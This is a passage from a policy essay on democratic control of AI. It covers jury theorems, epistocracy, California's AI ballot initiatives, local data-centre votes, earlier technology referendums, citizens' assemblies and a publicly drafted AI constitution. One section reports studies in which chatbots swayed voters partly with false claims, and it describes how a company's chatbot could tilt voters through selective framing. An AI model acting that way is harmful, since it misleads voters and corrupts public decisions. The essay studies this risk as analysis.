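In the same study, Grim and colleagues found a different weakness. Because the values on the circle were random, a program that did well on one circle was no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" programs were just the luckiest. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, success on one circle began to predict success on another. Once the values were smooth enough, the best performers narrowly beat the random teams. Random teams regained their lead when the programs could use a wider range of step sizes. Diversity therefore seems most useful when past success is a poor guide and there are many possible approaches. Those conditions may fit the search for ways to misuse a new model better than they fit routine testing.

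Even then, the simulation is weak support for a referendum because nobody in it votes. The programs share what they find and never replace an answer with a worse one. The simulation is better evidence for appointing panel members who use different methods. As Romaniega emphasises, the programs also all rank answers the same way, while people deciding about AI often disagree about which answers are better.

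### Questions without a correct answer

The jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer before anyone votes on it. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon has such an answer, but how much extra risk of an attack to accept in exchange for faster vaccine research depends at least partly on what people want.

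If a question has no correct answer, p has no value and the formula doesn't apply. Neither a majority vote among ten million people nor a panel of fifteen ethics professors is then more likely to be right than a majority vote among eleven people.

People who believe in moral facts can still apply the theorem to moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can also apply to a standard that a society has constructed for itself, provided the standard exists before the vote. But anyone using the theorem this way would have to show that voters are right more than half the time, and moral judgements can't be checked against anything like crash records. Steingrüber and Baum point out that supporters of democratic control over AI's values often base their case on doubt about whether value questions have correct answers, which conflicts with the theorem's assumption that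 they do.

A vote can still measure what people want. Most people know their own wishes better than a panel does, so to find out how many Americans would accept self-driving trucks, it is better to ask them than to have engineers guess. However, an ordinary ballot doesn't measure how strong preferences are, so the vote of Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, would count the same as that of someone hoping for slightly cheaper deliveries.

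Many proposals involve both facts and values. One person may vote against a pause in AI development because she thinks the danger is small, while another may vote against it because he thinks the danger is large but worth accepting for the benefits. The jury theorem applies to the first voter's judgement, but the ballots don't show which reason each voter had.

### Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

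Even if a question has a correct answer and experts are more likely to find it, it is unclear whether they may impose it on everyone else. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that incompetent voters may not impose their decisions on others. He compares them to a jury that wrongs a defendant by convicting without considering the evidence. As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains, the judge could not excuse that verdict by saying that 99% of juries decide competently.

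Brennan derives a competence principle from such cases. It requires that competent and reasonable people make any high-stakes decision the state imposes by force, and that they make it in a competent and reasonable way. He concludes that universal suffrage is unjust and that in most cases a moderate epistocracy, in which only sufficiently competent citizens vote, should replace it. His argument is most persuasive for something like frontier AI. If voters approved a model without looking at evidence that it could help make a weapon, and someone then used it to kill people, the size of the majority would not justify the decision to the victims' families.

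But Practical Ethics also notes that the principle identifies only who should not have authority. It might disqualify careless voters without giving AI researchers the right to take their place, and it would disqualify careless researchers too.

Another philosopher, David Estlund, had already argued against epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but argues that knowing more doesn't by itself give them authority over everyone else. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to search his house for cigarettes. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified (roughly, reasonable) points of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent, so the people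 left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. He also thinks democracy has authority partly because it can make better decisions than a coin toss, which is fair but no better than chance.

In Bryson Gillette's poll, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to have different attitudes to AI development from people who scored well on a quiz, so an electorate of self-declared experts might vote differently from one chosen by examination. Either way of choosing voters might also select people who share an unnoticed bias, and adding more of them would not correct it.

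In his later paper, Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement of acceptability to all qualified points of view, but he argues that universal suffrage is more unjust and that epistocracy would probably produce more just outcomes. His case for epistocracy in decisions about AI would be much stronger if there were a test of competence that the losing side also trusted. Without one, delegation avoids part of the problem. Voters or their representatives can authorise a panel to make certain decisions and can later dismiss it. The panel's members are chosen for their knowledge, but their authority comes from those who authorised the panel.

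Delegation doesn't settle which voters should delegate. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A common reason for giving citizens a vote is that they will have to live with the result, and with frontier AI, so will people in other countries. If someone used an American model to create a pandemic, it would kill people in Lagos and Jakarta who had no vote in the United States. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Children and future generations might live with the consequences longest, and no electorate includes them.

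Some effects of AI do not require a worldwide vote. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a shopping assistant whose built-in values prevent it from buying meat. They argue that its user is not coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself. Keeping several systems available would therefore make many deployment decisions easier to accept. It would help little with the decision to train a model that could cause a pandemic, because switching to another system would not protect people from the pandemic.

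The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote is hard to apply because the decision itself helps determine who is affected. Abandoning a dangerous model might affect mainly its developer and would-be customers, while releasing it might affect everyone, so someone would have to draw up the list of voters before knowing the result. Including everyone who might be affected would avoid this, but would give the whole world a vote on a great many decisions. Equal votes would also ignore large differences in what people stand to lose. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with deep moral disagreements may agree only on rules too weak to constrain an AI system. Whoever then strengthened the rules would again be imposing values on the rest. An international treaty could give foreigners a say without a world referendum, but governments would negotiate it, and some of them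 do not let their own citizens vote freely.

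## What can a referendum or ballot measure settle?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided dozens of local questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Californians nearly voted that day on two AI proposals, one about how chatbots interact with children and one that would have let a state commission limit what AI systems can do, but the sponsors dropped both in February. A vote is a good way to find out what people want, but the people who write the question, pay to get it on the ballot and carry out the decision can all change the result.

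### From a draft to a law

When a government calls a referendum, it or its parliament writes the question. In a ballot initiative, the sponsors usually write a complete law, and voters must accept or reject all of it. A Californian who likes a proposal's safety audits but thinks its penalties are too low can't say so on the ballot. The state's attorney general writes the official title and summary that go on the petitions (California Secretary of State, 2026), and these can give a different impression from the sponsor's name for the measure. Alexander Oldham's *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026) sounds like a law about jobs, but the attorney general's title for it, "Regulates certain large artificial intelligence (AI) companies", doesn't mention workers.

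Next, the sponsors have to collect signatures. To put a new law on California's 2026 ballot, they needed 546,651, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Campaigns in 2024 spent an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). At that rate, the signatures alone would cost about $8.2 million. In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) counted 2,152 initiatives since the state adopted the process in 1911. Only 19% got enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of those, so about one proposal in fifteen became law. So at state level, those who can afford a signature drive largely decide what people vote on. Qualifying a measure is much easier in a small town.

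Most voters don't study the text of a ballot measure. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians find initiatives complicated, look at who supports and opposes them, and vote no when in doubt. Voting no when in doubt favours whoever is content with the existing rules, which for frontier models leave most decisions to the companies.

The method of counting matters most when two measures conflict. In California, if voters approve both, the one with more yes votes wins. If 55% approve a strict law and 60% approve a mild one, only the mild law takes effect, even if most voters preferred the strict one. Switzerland avoids this when its parliament puts a counterproposal on the same ballot as an initiative, because voters can approve both and also choose which they prefer.

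A successful vote may have little legal effect. Some referendums are advisory, and a binding local or state vote can conflict with higher law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to start legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, though Klaus and colleagues note that the order suggested leaving lawful child safety rules to the states.

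California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by initiative without voters' approval, unless the initiative allows it. This makes it harder for lobbyists to weaken the law, but also harder for legislators to fix its mistakes. Because AI changes every few months, the amendment clause in an AI initiative may matter as much as the safety rules.

### California's chatbot initiatives

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored a 2025 California bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations with them. A companion chatbot can sustain something like a relationship with its user, and California's definition can include ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. That month, Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative that would impose similar restrictions,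 ban smartphones during the school day, and provide damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media.

OpenAI filed its own initiative on December 5. CalMatters reported that it largely repeated a weaker chatbot law that Newsom had already signed. If both measures had passed and OpenAI's had won more votes, Californians would have voted for new protections and got roughly the ones they already had. OpenAI's version would also have been harder to strengthen, because amending it required two-thirds of the legislature, while Steyer's required only a simple majority. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the existing law, objected that OpenAI had taken the law's language and made it harder to improve.

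In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). Steyer said he didn't want to confuse voters with competing measures. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*). The merged measure required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. It dropped the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It relied on the attorney general and financial penalties for enforcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

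Sources disagreed about the measure's legal form. Padilla and CalMatters described it as an amendment to the state constitution, which would have needed 874,641 signatures. Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* listed it as an ordinary law needing 546,651. Padilla supported much of the measure's content but argued that a constitutional amendment would be too hard to revise and that legislative hearings would let more people comment.

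Other child safety and consumer groups opposed it more strongly. In a letter described in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, they warned that its definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress and could shield companies from liability. John Bennett, who led one of the groups, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and pointed out that the two-thirds rule would make it hard to respond to new dangers within a year or two. After meeting critics in February, the sponsors shelved the measure and turned to the legislature. OpenAI then funded a coalition to support the effort, and The San Francisco Standard reported in April that some of the children's groups it approached hadn't known the company was behind it.

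The legislature's bill, SB 1119, built on the initiative's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The July version also let children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, sue the companies. A late amendment narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cited a Politico story. The same story said that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation. Gizmodo's source denied that the two spoke directly that week, and nobody has shown that OpenAI caused the amendment. OpenAI announced its support for the bill on August 31, shortly before it passed, in O'Leary's *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026).

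Newsom signed the bill on September 10 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

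An initiative that never reached the ballot probably helped produce a law, because the threat of a vote gave both sides a reason to negotiate. California lets sponsors withdraw a measure before the election to allow such compromises. How much the threat mattered is unclear, since Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed the old one, and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths put pressure on everyone. But the legislature could hear objections and rewrite the text, which voters in November could not have done.

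### The measures that would have limited capability

All of this concerned how companies could offer existing chatbots to children. Oldham's two initiatives went further by regulating the expansion of AI systems. One would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven members appointed for their expertise. Companies would have had to submit a safety plan covering job losses, safety and loss of human control, and to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. If the plan was inadequate, the commission could have limited the expansion, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The other initiative would have required AI nonprofits and public benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated public purpose, to get a second commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems.

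The state cleared both measures for signature gathering in early February, and Oldham withdrew them on February 26. He told Politico that OpenAI had pressured him to withdraw them after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Oldham said he had written the proposals himself, with legal help from chatbots. He had no experience of political campaigns and probably could not have collected half a million signatures anyway.

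The measures are still a useful example of how a vote could influence decisions about AI capability. Californians would have decided whether a public body should have the power to judge models and what kind of people should sit on it. Voters can settle those questions in advance, without seeing confidential test results or voting again each time a company wants to train a model. Others would have chosen the commissioners and assessed the plans.

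A state commission could have caused serious trouble for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, but not for a laboratory in China. Companies might also have challenged the law in court or left California, though leaving would have been expensive.

### What the data-centre votes decided

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects such as 100-megawatt data centres, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. They were not voting on whether to accept a data centre.

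Many of the successful measures were narrower than a ban. The most common approach, particularly in the Midwest, was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That limit often leaves room for a data centre for ordinary business computing but rules out the huge campuses that AI companies want. Others stopped new projects for a period such as 180 days, or required officials to get voters' approval before allowing a project. A few places chose outright bans, including the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, where 76% and 77% voted in favour. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

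Other trackers gave different totals. Engadget reported 45 measures the day after the vote, while WOWO, an Indiana radio station, cited the Ohio Capital Journal's count of 47. Much of the difference probably comes from what each tracker counted as one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, asked voters about four zoning changes on the same day, which could count as one measure or four. Some counts also came out before every place had reported its results. But every tracker found only one defeat for opponents of data centres.

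The Wilmington result also suggests that voters understood what they were voting on. About 80% voted no to each change because it would have allowed data centres. In other Ohio towns, similar majorities voted yes to bans. If people had simply been rejecting anything unfamiliar, the bans should have done worse.

The 40 out of 41 figure is not a reliable measure of national opinion. Citizens started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones, and people are more likely to organise a petition where opposition is already strong. But surveys have also found opposition to data centres. In an August poll by the news outlet Heatmap, quoted by The New Republic, 75% of Americans opposed them in their own communities.

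These were good questions for a local vote. Residents would live with the noise, the water use and perhaps higher electricity bills, and they knew better than an outside panel how much the jobs and tax revenue were worth to them. A town could be right not to want a huge data centre, but the measures were weaker on how to define one. Critics quoted by the National Law Review say the megawatt thresholds are hard to measure and rest on old figures for the size of an average facility.

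In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta. An industry group responded to the national results with a voluntary pledge on transparency, local investment and the strain on power and water supplies.

Whether they will affect how capable AI becomes is much less clear. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and developers can take new ones elsewhere. The National Law Review suggests that existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less new competition, and developers can still train frontier models in them. Not every campaigner wanted to slow AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the successful campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said that she doesn't oppose AI but objects to how the industry treats local communities.

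Enough local refusals could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. A statewide rule would have a larger effect. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts in the state. If many large states adopted similar bans, companies might have to delay their next models or train them abroad. The November votes were far too limited to have that effect. More local votes on whether to finance or prohibit data centres were scheduled for December 1 in Arkansas and December 15 in North Dakota.

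### Five earlier votes on technology

For decades, voters have decided questions about controversial technologies, often against the advice of scientists or governments. Five of these votes show how much the outcomes can vary.

| Vote | Result | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978: start the Zwentendorf nuclear plant | 50.5% against | The plant never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power |
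| Switzerland, 1998: ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and related patents | 66.7% against | Parliament passed a law to regulate genetic engineering |
| California, 2004: borrow $3 billion for stem cell research | 59% in favour | Voters approved another $5.5 billion in 2020 |
| Switzerland, 2005: stop commercial growing of modified crops for five years | 55.7% in favour | Parliament extended the ban repeatedly |
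| California, 2012: label genetically modified food | 51.4% against | Congress required disclosure nationwide in 2016 |

Austria had already built the Zwentendorf reactor when it voted, so this was close to a deployment decision. The government and much of industry wanted to start the reactor. Scientists had argued on both sides in public debates that the government organised in 1976 and 1977, so voters had no single expert opinion to follow. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some of his opponents probably cared more about removing him than about reactor safety. He lost by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, but stayed in office and won the next general election comfortably.

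The decision lasted even though the result was narrow and muddled and a petition to reopen the question attracted over 400,000 signatures in 1980. Parliament had passed its ban within weeks of the vote, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made nuclear power far less popular. The decision was also simple to enforce because it concerned a single plant, in a known location, that Austria controlled.

The two Swiss votes are more encouraging for people who think voters can draw careful distinctions. The 1998 initiative would have stopped much medical research. Scientists marched against it, and voters rejected it by two to one. The 2005 initiative restricted commercial farming but left research alone, and voters approved it although the government and parliament recommended rejecting it. The results are consistent with the Swiss separating research from its commercial use, but they don't prove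 it, because the votes were seven years apart and the campaigns were different.

The five-year ban was supposed to give scientists time to find out more. The government paid for a national research programme, which reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from genetically modified plants. Parliament has kept extending the ban anyway, for reasons that safety research could not resolve. Consumers had seen little benefit from modified crops, and many farmers valued being able to sell their produce as unmodified. A temporary pause in AI development would probably face similar arguments for extending it when it was due to end, whatever safety research had found by then.

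California's stem cell vote followed President Bush's decision in 2001 to restrict federal money for research on embryonic stem cells. Many leading scientists supported the initiative, but the central disagreement was about the moral status of a human embryo, which no experiment could settle. The vote did settle whether California would pay for the research, and that decision has lasted. Supporters spent about $35 million and their opponents less than $1 million. Robert Klein, a property developer who led the campaign and helped write the measure, then became the first chairman of the agency that distributed the money. The agency's board included people from universities eligible for its grants, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine criticised the conflicts of interest. These problems were hard to fix because amending the original measure required 70% of both houses of the legislature. President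 Obama had relaxed the federal restrictions in 2009, which removed much of the original reason for a state agency.

Voters rejected compulsory food labels, as major scientific organisations had wanted. Shortly before the election, the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said the labels would mislead and alarm consumers. Support fell from about 60% in a September poll to 48.6% on election day. It is impossible to say how much of this fall was due to scientists. Food and agricultural companies also spent about $46 million opposing the measure, roughly five times as much as its supporters spent. The defeat kept labels out of California for only a few years. Vermont passed its own labelling law in 2014, which Congress replaced with a national disclosure rule.

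Voters therefore sided with most of the experts in three of these votes and against them in one, and in Austria the experts were divided. Agreement with experts doesn't explain which results lasted. The Swiss farming ban has been very durable, while the decision against food labels was not. Durability depended more on whether legislators were willing to maintain the result and whether another government could overrule it. A vote against training a frontier model would be weak on the second point, since no electorate controls every laboratory that might train one.

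### Fear, wording and money

Critics often object that voters would decide about AI out of fear, and the timing of a vote can make a difference. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, about 94% of Italian voters rejected plans to return to nuclear power. But fear is sometimes a reasonable response to evidence, and voters don't always give in to it. In 1998, the Swiss heard frightening predictions about genetic engineering and voted to allow it. Frightening advertisements can also protect a technology, as when opponents of labels on genetically engineered food in California warned families about higher grocery bills. A long delay between proposing a measure and voting on it would help people judge whether a recent accident had revealed a lasting danger.

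Wording is harder to deal with. The AI Policy Institute's survey showed how much support for a data-centre ban depends on the alternative, and a referendum can restrict the alternatives even more. Sweden's 1980 advisory vote on nuclear power offered three options, all of which involved eventually phasing it out. Parliament then chose 2010 as the end date, but several reactors are still running. An independent body could test a question on ordinary people before the campaign, as Britain's Electoral Commission does. This would catch confusing language, but it might not reveal that an option is missing.

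The evidence on whether money decides ballot measures is mixed. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at defeating Californian initiatives than at passing them. The campaign against food labels fits this pattern, but Proposition 22 passed in 2020 after Uber, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million on it. The initiative exempted them from having to treat their drivers as employees. In 2026 the data-centre industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group quoted by Mother Jones, and lost almost everywhere. The group has an interest in exaggerating that figure, but even if the advantage was much smaller, the losses would show that money can't win a vote for a sufficiently unpopular cause. Spending may influence voters more on an abstract question about frontier models than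 on a data centre near their homes.

### Could AI manipulate a vote about AI?

David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that generative AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent while damaging the debate that makes them legitimate. Altman, a political scientist in Chile who studies direct democracy, expects AI to help at every stage. It can draft a legally sound proposal, identify the people most likely to sign, create fake supporters online, and give every voter a different argument.

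In an early example of drafting with AI, Oldham, who had no political experience, used chatbots to help him write two proposed state laws, and both cleared the official review. David Altman treats the need for lawyers as a useful filter that AI has removed, but it also unfairly kept out people without money. Oldham still needed 546,651 signatures from registered voters, though tools for finding supporters may make those easier to collect.

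There is good evidence that AI can persuade voters. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular side. In the American, Canadian and Polish elections they studied, the conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The chatbots also had large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it false.

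The part of the argument about personal messages looks weaker. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade and telling it to supply plenty of information mattered more, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Participants in both studies had agreed to have these conversations, whereas ordinary voters can end the conversation. Both sides in a campaign can also use the same tools, though some danger remains because a side willing to spread false claims may have an advantage.

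Voters who go to a chatbot for neutral help may also get wrong answers. In early 2024 a group called the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other experts to rate five leading models' answers to questions about voting, and they judged about half inaccurate. Models have improved a lot since then, but an accurate summary can still leave out what matters. David Altman worries that people who read a short AI summary of a complicated law will feel informed without noticing its trade-offs. A summary of OpenAI's first chatbot initiative, for example, could have listed every protection correctly without mentioning that most were already law, or that the measure would cancel a stricter rival.

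A further problem with a vote about AI, unlike one about nuclear power, is that many voters would get their information from products made by the companies whose future they were deciding. A company's chatbot could influence voters without lying, by describing the benefits of new models a little more vividly than the risks, and no two voters would see the same answer. This is a conflict of interest even if no company takes advantage of it. Regulators could require companies to let independent researchers test their chatbots' answers about any measure that affects the companies, and to publish the results before the vote.

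David Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political material, independent audits, penalties for large fake campaigns, and a required period of public debate after a measure qualifies and before the vote. He accepts that people can remove or alter the labels. The debate period is probably the most useful for ballot measures, because it gives journalists and opponents time to find false claims, even if some AI-generated material goes undetected. It would be too slow for an urgent decision about a model that is nearly finished.

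### Should Britain hold a referendum on AI?

In written evidence to a parliamentary committee on AI in financial services, the legal scholar Virág Blazsek argues that the United Kingdom should hold a referendum on the fundamental questions of AI (*Written Evidence by Dr Virág Blazsek (AIFS0014) to the UK Parliament*, 2025). She considers these questions still open and argues that different answers lead to very different kinds of regulation. Because AI could reshape the economy and people's lives, she believes a government should not choose between those answers without the public's authority.

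She makes a strong case that a referendum would carry authority. The British have never had a direct say in whether companies should build systems more capable than people, and a general election mixes that choice with taxes, hospitals and every other issue. A referendum campaign would also force politicians to explain their positions. But it is hard to turn fundamental questions into something that a voter can answer and a government can carry out. A majority cannot settle some of them, such as whether an AI system could be conscious. Others, such as "Should AI serve humanity?", are too vague for a regulator to act on the result.

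In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union without choosing what should replace membership, and Parliament spent more than three years arguing about what they had meant. In the 2011 referendum on the voting system, by contrast, Parliament had already passed the detailed rules for the alternative, and the law required ministers to bring them into force if voters said yes. Voters rejected the alternative, which settled the matter.

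A referendum on AI would do better to follow the 2011 example. Parliament could pass a law letting a regulator stop the training of models above a capability threshold, then ask voters whether the law should take effect. Voters who wanted a different threshold would still have to accept or reject the whole law, so Parliament would need to consult widely before the vote. If voters said yes, the law would apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, at least for the models it trains in Britain. The law could not stop Google from training models in the United States, but the vote would give British ministers a public mandate to negotiate for limits there too.

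## Can citizens' assemblies bring public and expert understanding together?

Voters in a referendum accept or reject a text that somebody else wrote, usually without having met an expert on the subject. Members of a citizens' assembly spend days with experts and can often write their own proposals. Governments and companies in several countries have tried this kind of deliberation on AI. Participants learned about the subject and some changed their minds, but the sponsors nearly always chose the questions.

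### From the lottery to the official response

An assembly usually starts with a large random mailing. For a 2024 panel on AI, the Belgian government sent 16,200 invitations. More than 1,000 people were interested, and the organisers chose 60 of them to match the population in gender, age, language and type of area, according to the OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes inviting a random sample of the population and then holding a lottery among those who accept as standard practice.

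Only about 6% of the invited Belgians came forward. Balancing the group by age or language doesn't correct for everyone in it being willing to give up weekends to talk about AI. Two participants interviewed for The Brussels Times' *'We all want a similar outcome'* knew a fair amount about AI before they arrived, although a reporter may find such people easier to quote.

The members read briefing papers, then listen to and question experts who disagree with each other. Most discussion takes place in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop confident speakers from taking over. The groups draft recommendations and the whole assembly votes on them. The sponsor then responds, ideally by explaining which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. In most countries no law requires it to do so.

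The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. It begins like a citizens' assembly but ends with a private questionnaire, which participants also fill in before the discussions. Researchers can then measure how opinions changed and compare them with those of a control group that didn't take part. Participants don't have to agree with the group, but they also don't write the proposals they rate. Most of the numerical evidence about deliberation on AI comes from these polls.

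### Who sets the agenda?

In October 2023 Meta ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Meta called the poll a Community Forum. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Meta chose the four countries: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. Stanford's software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people and intervening when someone was rude.

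The forum dealt only with what this report calls deployment decisions. The participants rated 38 proposals under twelve headings, all about how a chatbot should behave or what people should be allowed to do with one. They could question the experts, but they were not there to discuss whether Meta should build more capable models or how fast.

*From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites can't easily manipulate deliberative groups through framing. Members given a slanted briefing also hear other witnesses and can ask what the briefing left out. The finding is less reassuring when organisers keep a topic off the agenda altogether. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot picks the subjects for assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate what they recommend. An AI company could likewise let citizens choose the topics for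 its assemblies, but it would have to accept that they might start with its next training run.

### What participants learned and how their views moved

The 1,545 people in Meta's forum answered five factual questions before and after the weekend. The table shows the results for three of them and the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
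|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| Picked an accurate definition of how chatbots work | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| Knew what data language models train on | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |
| Thought AI had a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

After two days of discussing chatbots, most of the American participants still couldn't pick out the correct description of how a chatbot works, even though the answers were in the briefing material. A weekend clearly doesn't turn residents into experts, but many of the proposals didn't require expertise. For example, people don't need to know what data a chatbot learned from to decide whether a man should tell his date that it wrote his messages.

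Support rose for some proposals and fell for others. German support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26% to 37%, though half of the Germans still opposed it. American support for letting people use chatbots in any legal way fell from 46% to 42%. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support for letting a chatbot draw on past conversations without telling the user fell by about 30 percentage points, but that group had only about 50 people. Other views barely changed. By the end, 73% to 78% of participants in each country wanted developers to train chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, slightly more than before in most countries.

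These percentages are changes among participants, so they include any effect of answering the same survey twice. To separate out such effects, the organisers also surveyed 1,108 people who did not deliberate. Chang and colleagues consider the weighted results representative of each country's population, which is generous because participants came from the polling firm YouGov's volunteer panels and only 9.4% of the people YouGov first interviewed took part.

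A Norwegian experiment supports this. Participants spent five hours discussing where AI should help with decisions, and the University of Bergen reports that they felt they knew more about AI afterwards than a control group did and had become more positive about such uses. The audience at the Harvard talk on extinction moved in the opposite direction after about an hour. The deficit model can't explain both results, but the subject matter might. People tend to warm to AI when they learn what a chatbot can do for them, but not when they learn how AI might kill them. An assembly on whether to train a stronger model would need both kinds of material, and whoever decided the proportions would have considerable influence over the result.

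Deliberation can also produce more conditional answers than a referendum. In November 2025 the Stanford lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere took part, and academics and nonprofits vetted the briefing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk work but were wary of medical and financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before the final step. A company can act on that condition much more easily than on a finding that people are "concerned" about agents. Participants also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing from their location or language.

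The lab also works on questions that don't come from companies. A month earlier, it had brought together 202 Americans and a separate group of 52 Coloradans to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

Belgium's panel was closer to a traditional citizens' assembly. Its 60 members met over three weekends, overseen by a committee, according to the panel's own report, published by Missions Publiques. The Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* reports that their nine key messages called for a responsible but ambitious approach to AI. It also reports that they considered deepfakes, convincing fake images or recordings of real people, a higher risk than the European Union's AI Act does. The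 Act mostly requires people to label them. Experts can measure how often deepfakes fool people, but how much a society should mind is partly a question of values, which the panel could help answer. The panel could no longer change the law, however, because the European Parliament had adopted the Act earlier in the month when The Brussels Times visited.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

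Deliberations on AI normally end in a report, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used public input to train a model. They asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow.

The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree, pass or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers kept the statements that had broad support in both. They removed duplicates, reworded the remaining statements as principles and trained a model on them. They then compared it with a model trained in the same way on principles Anthropic had written.

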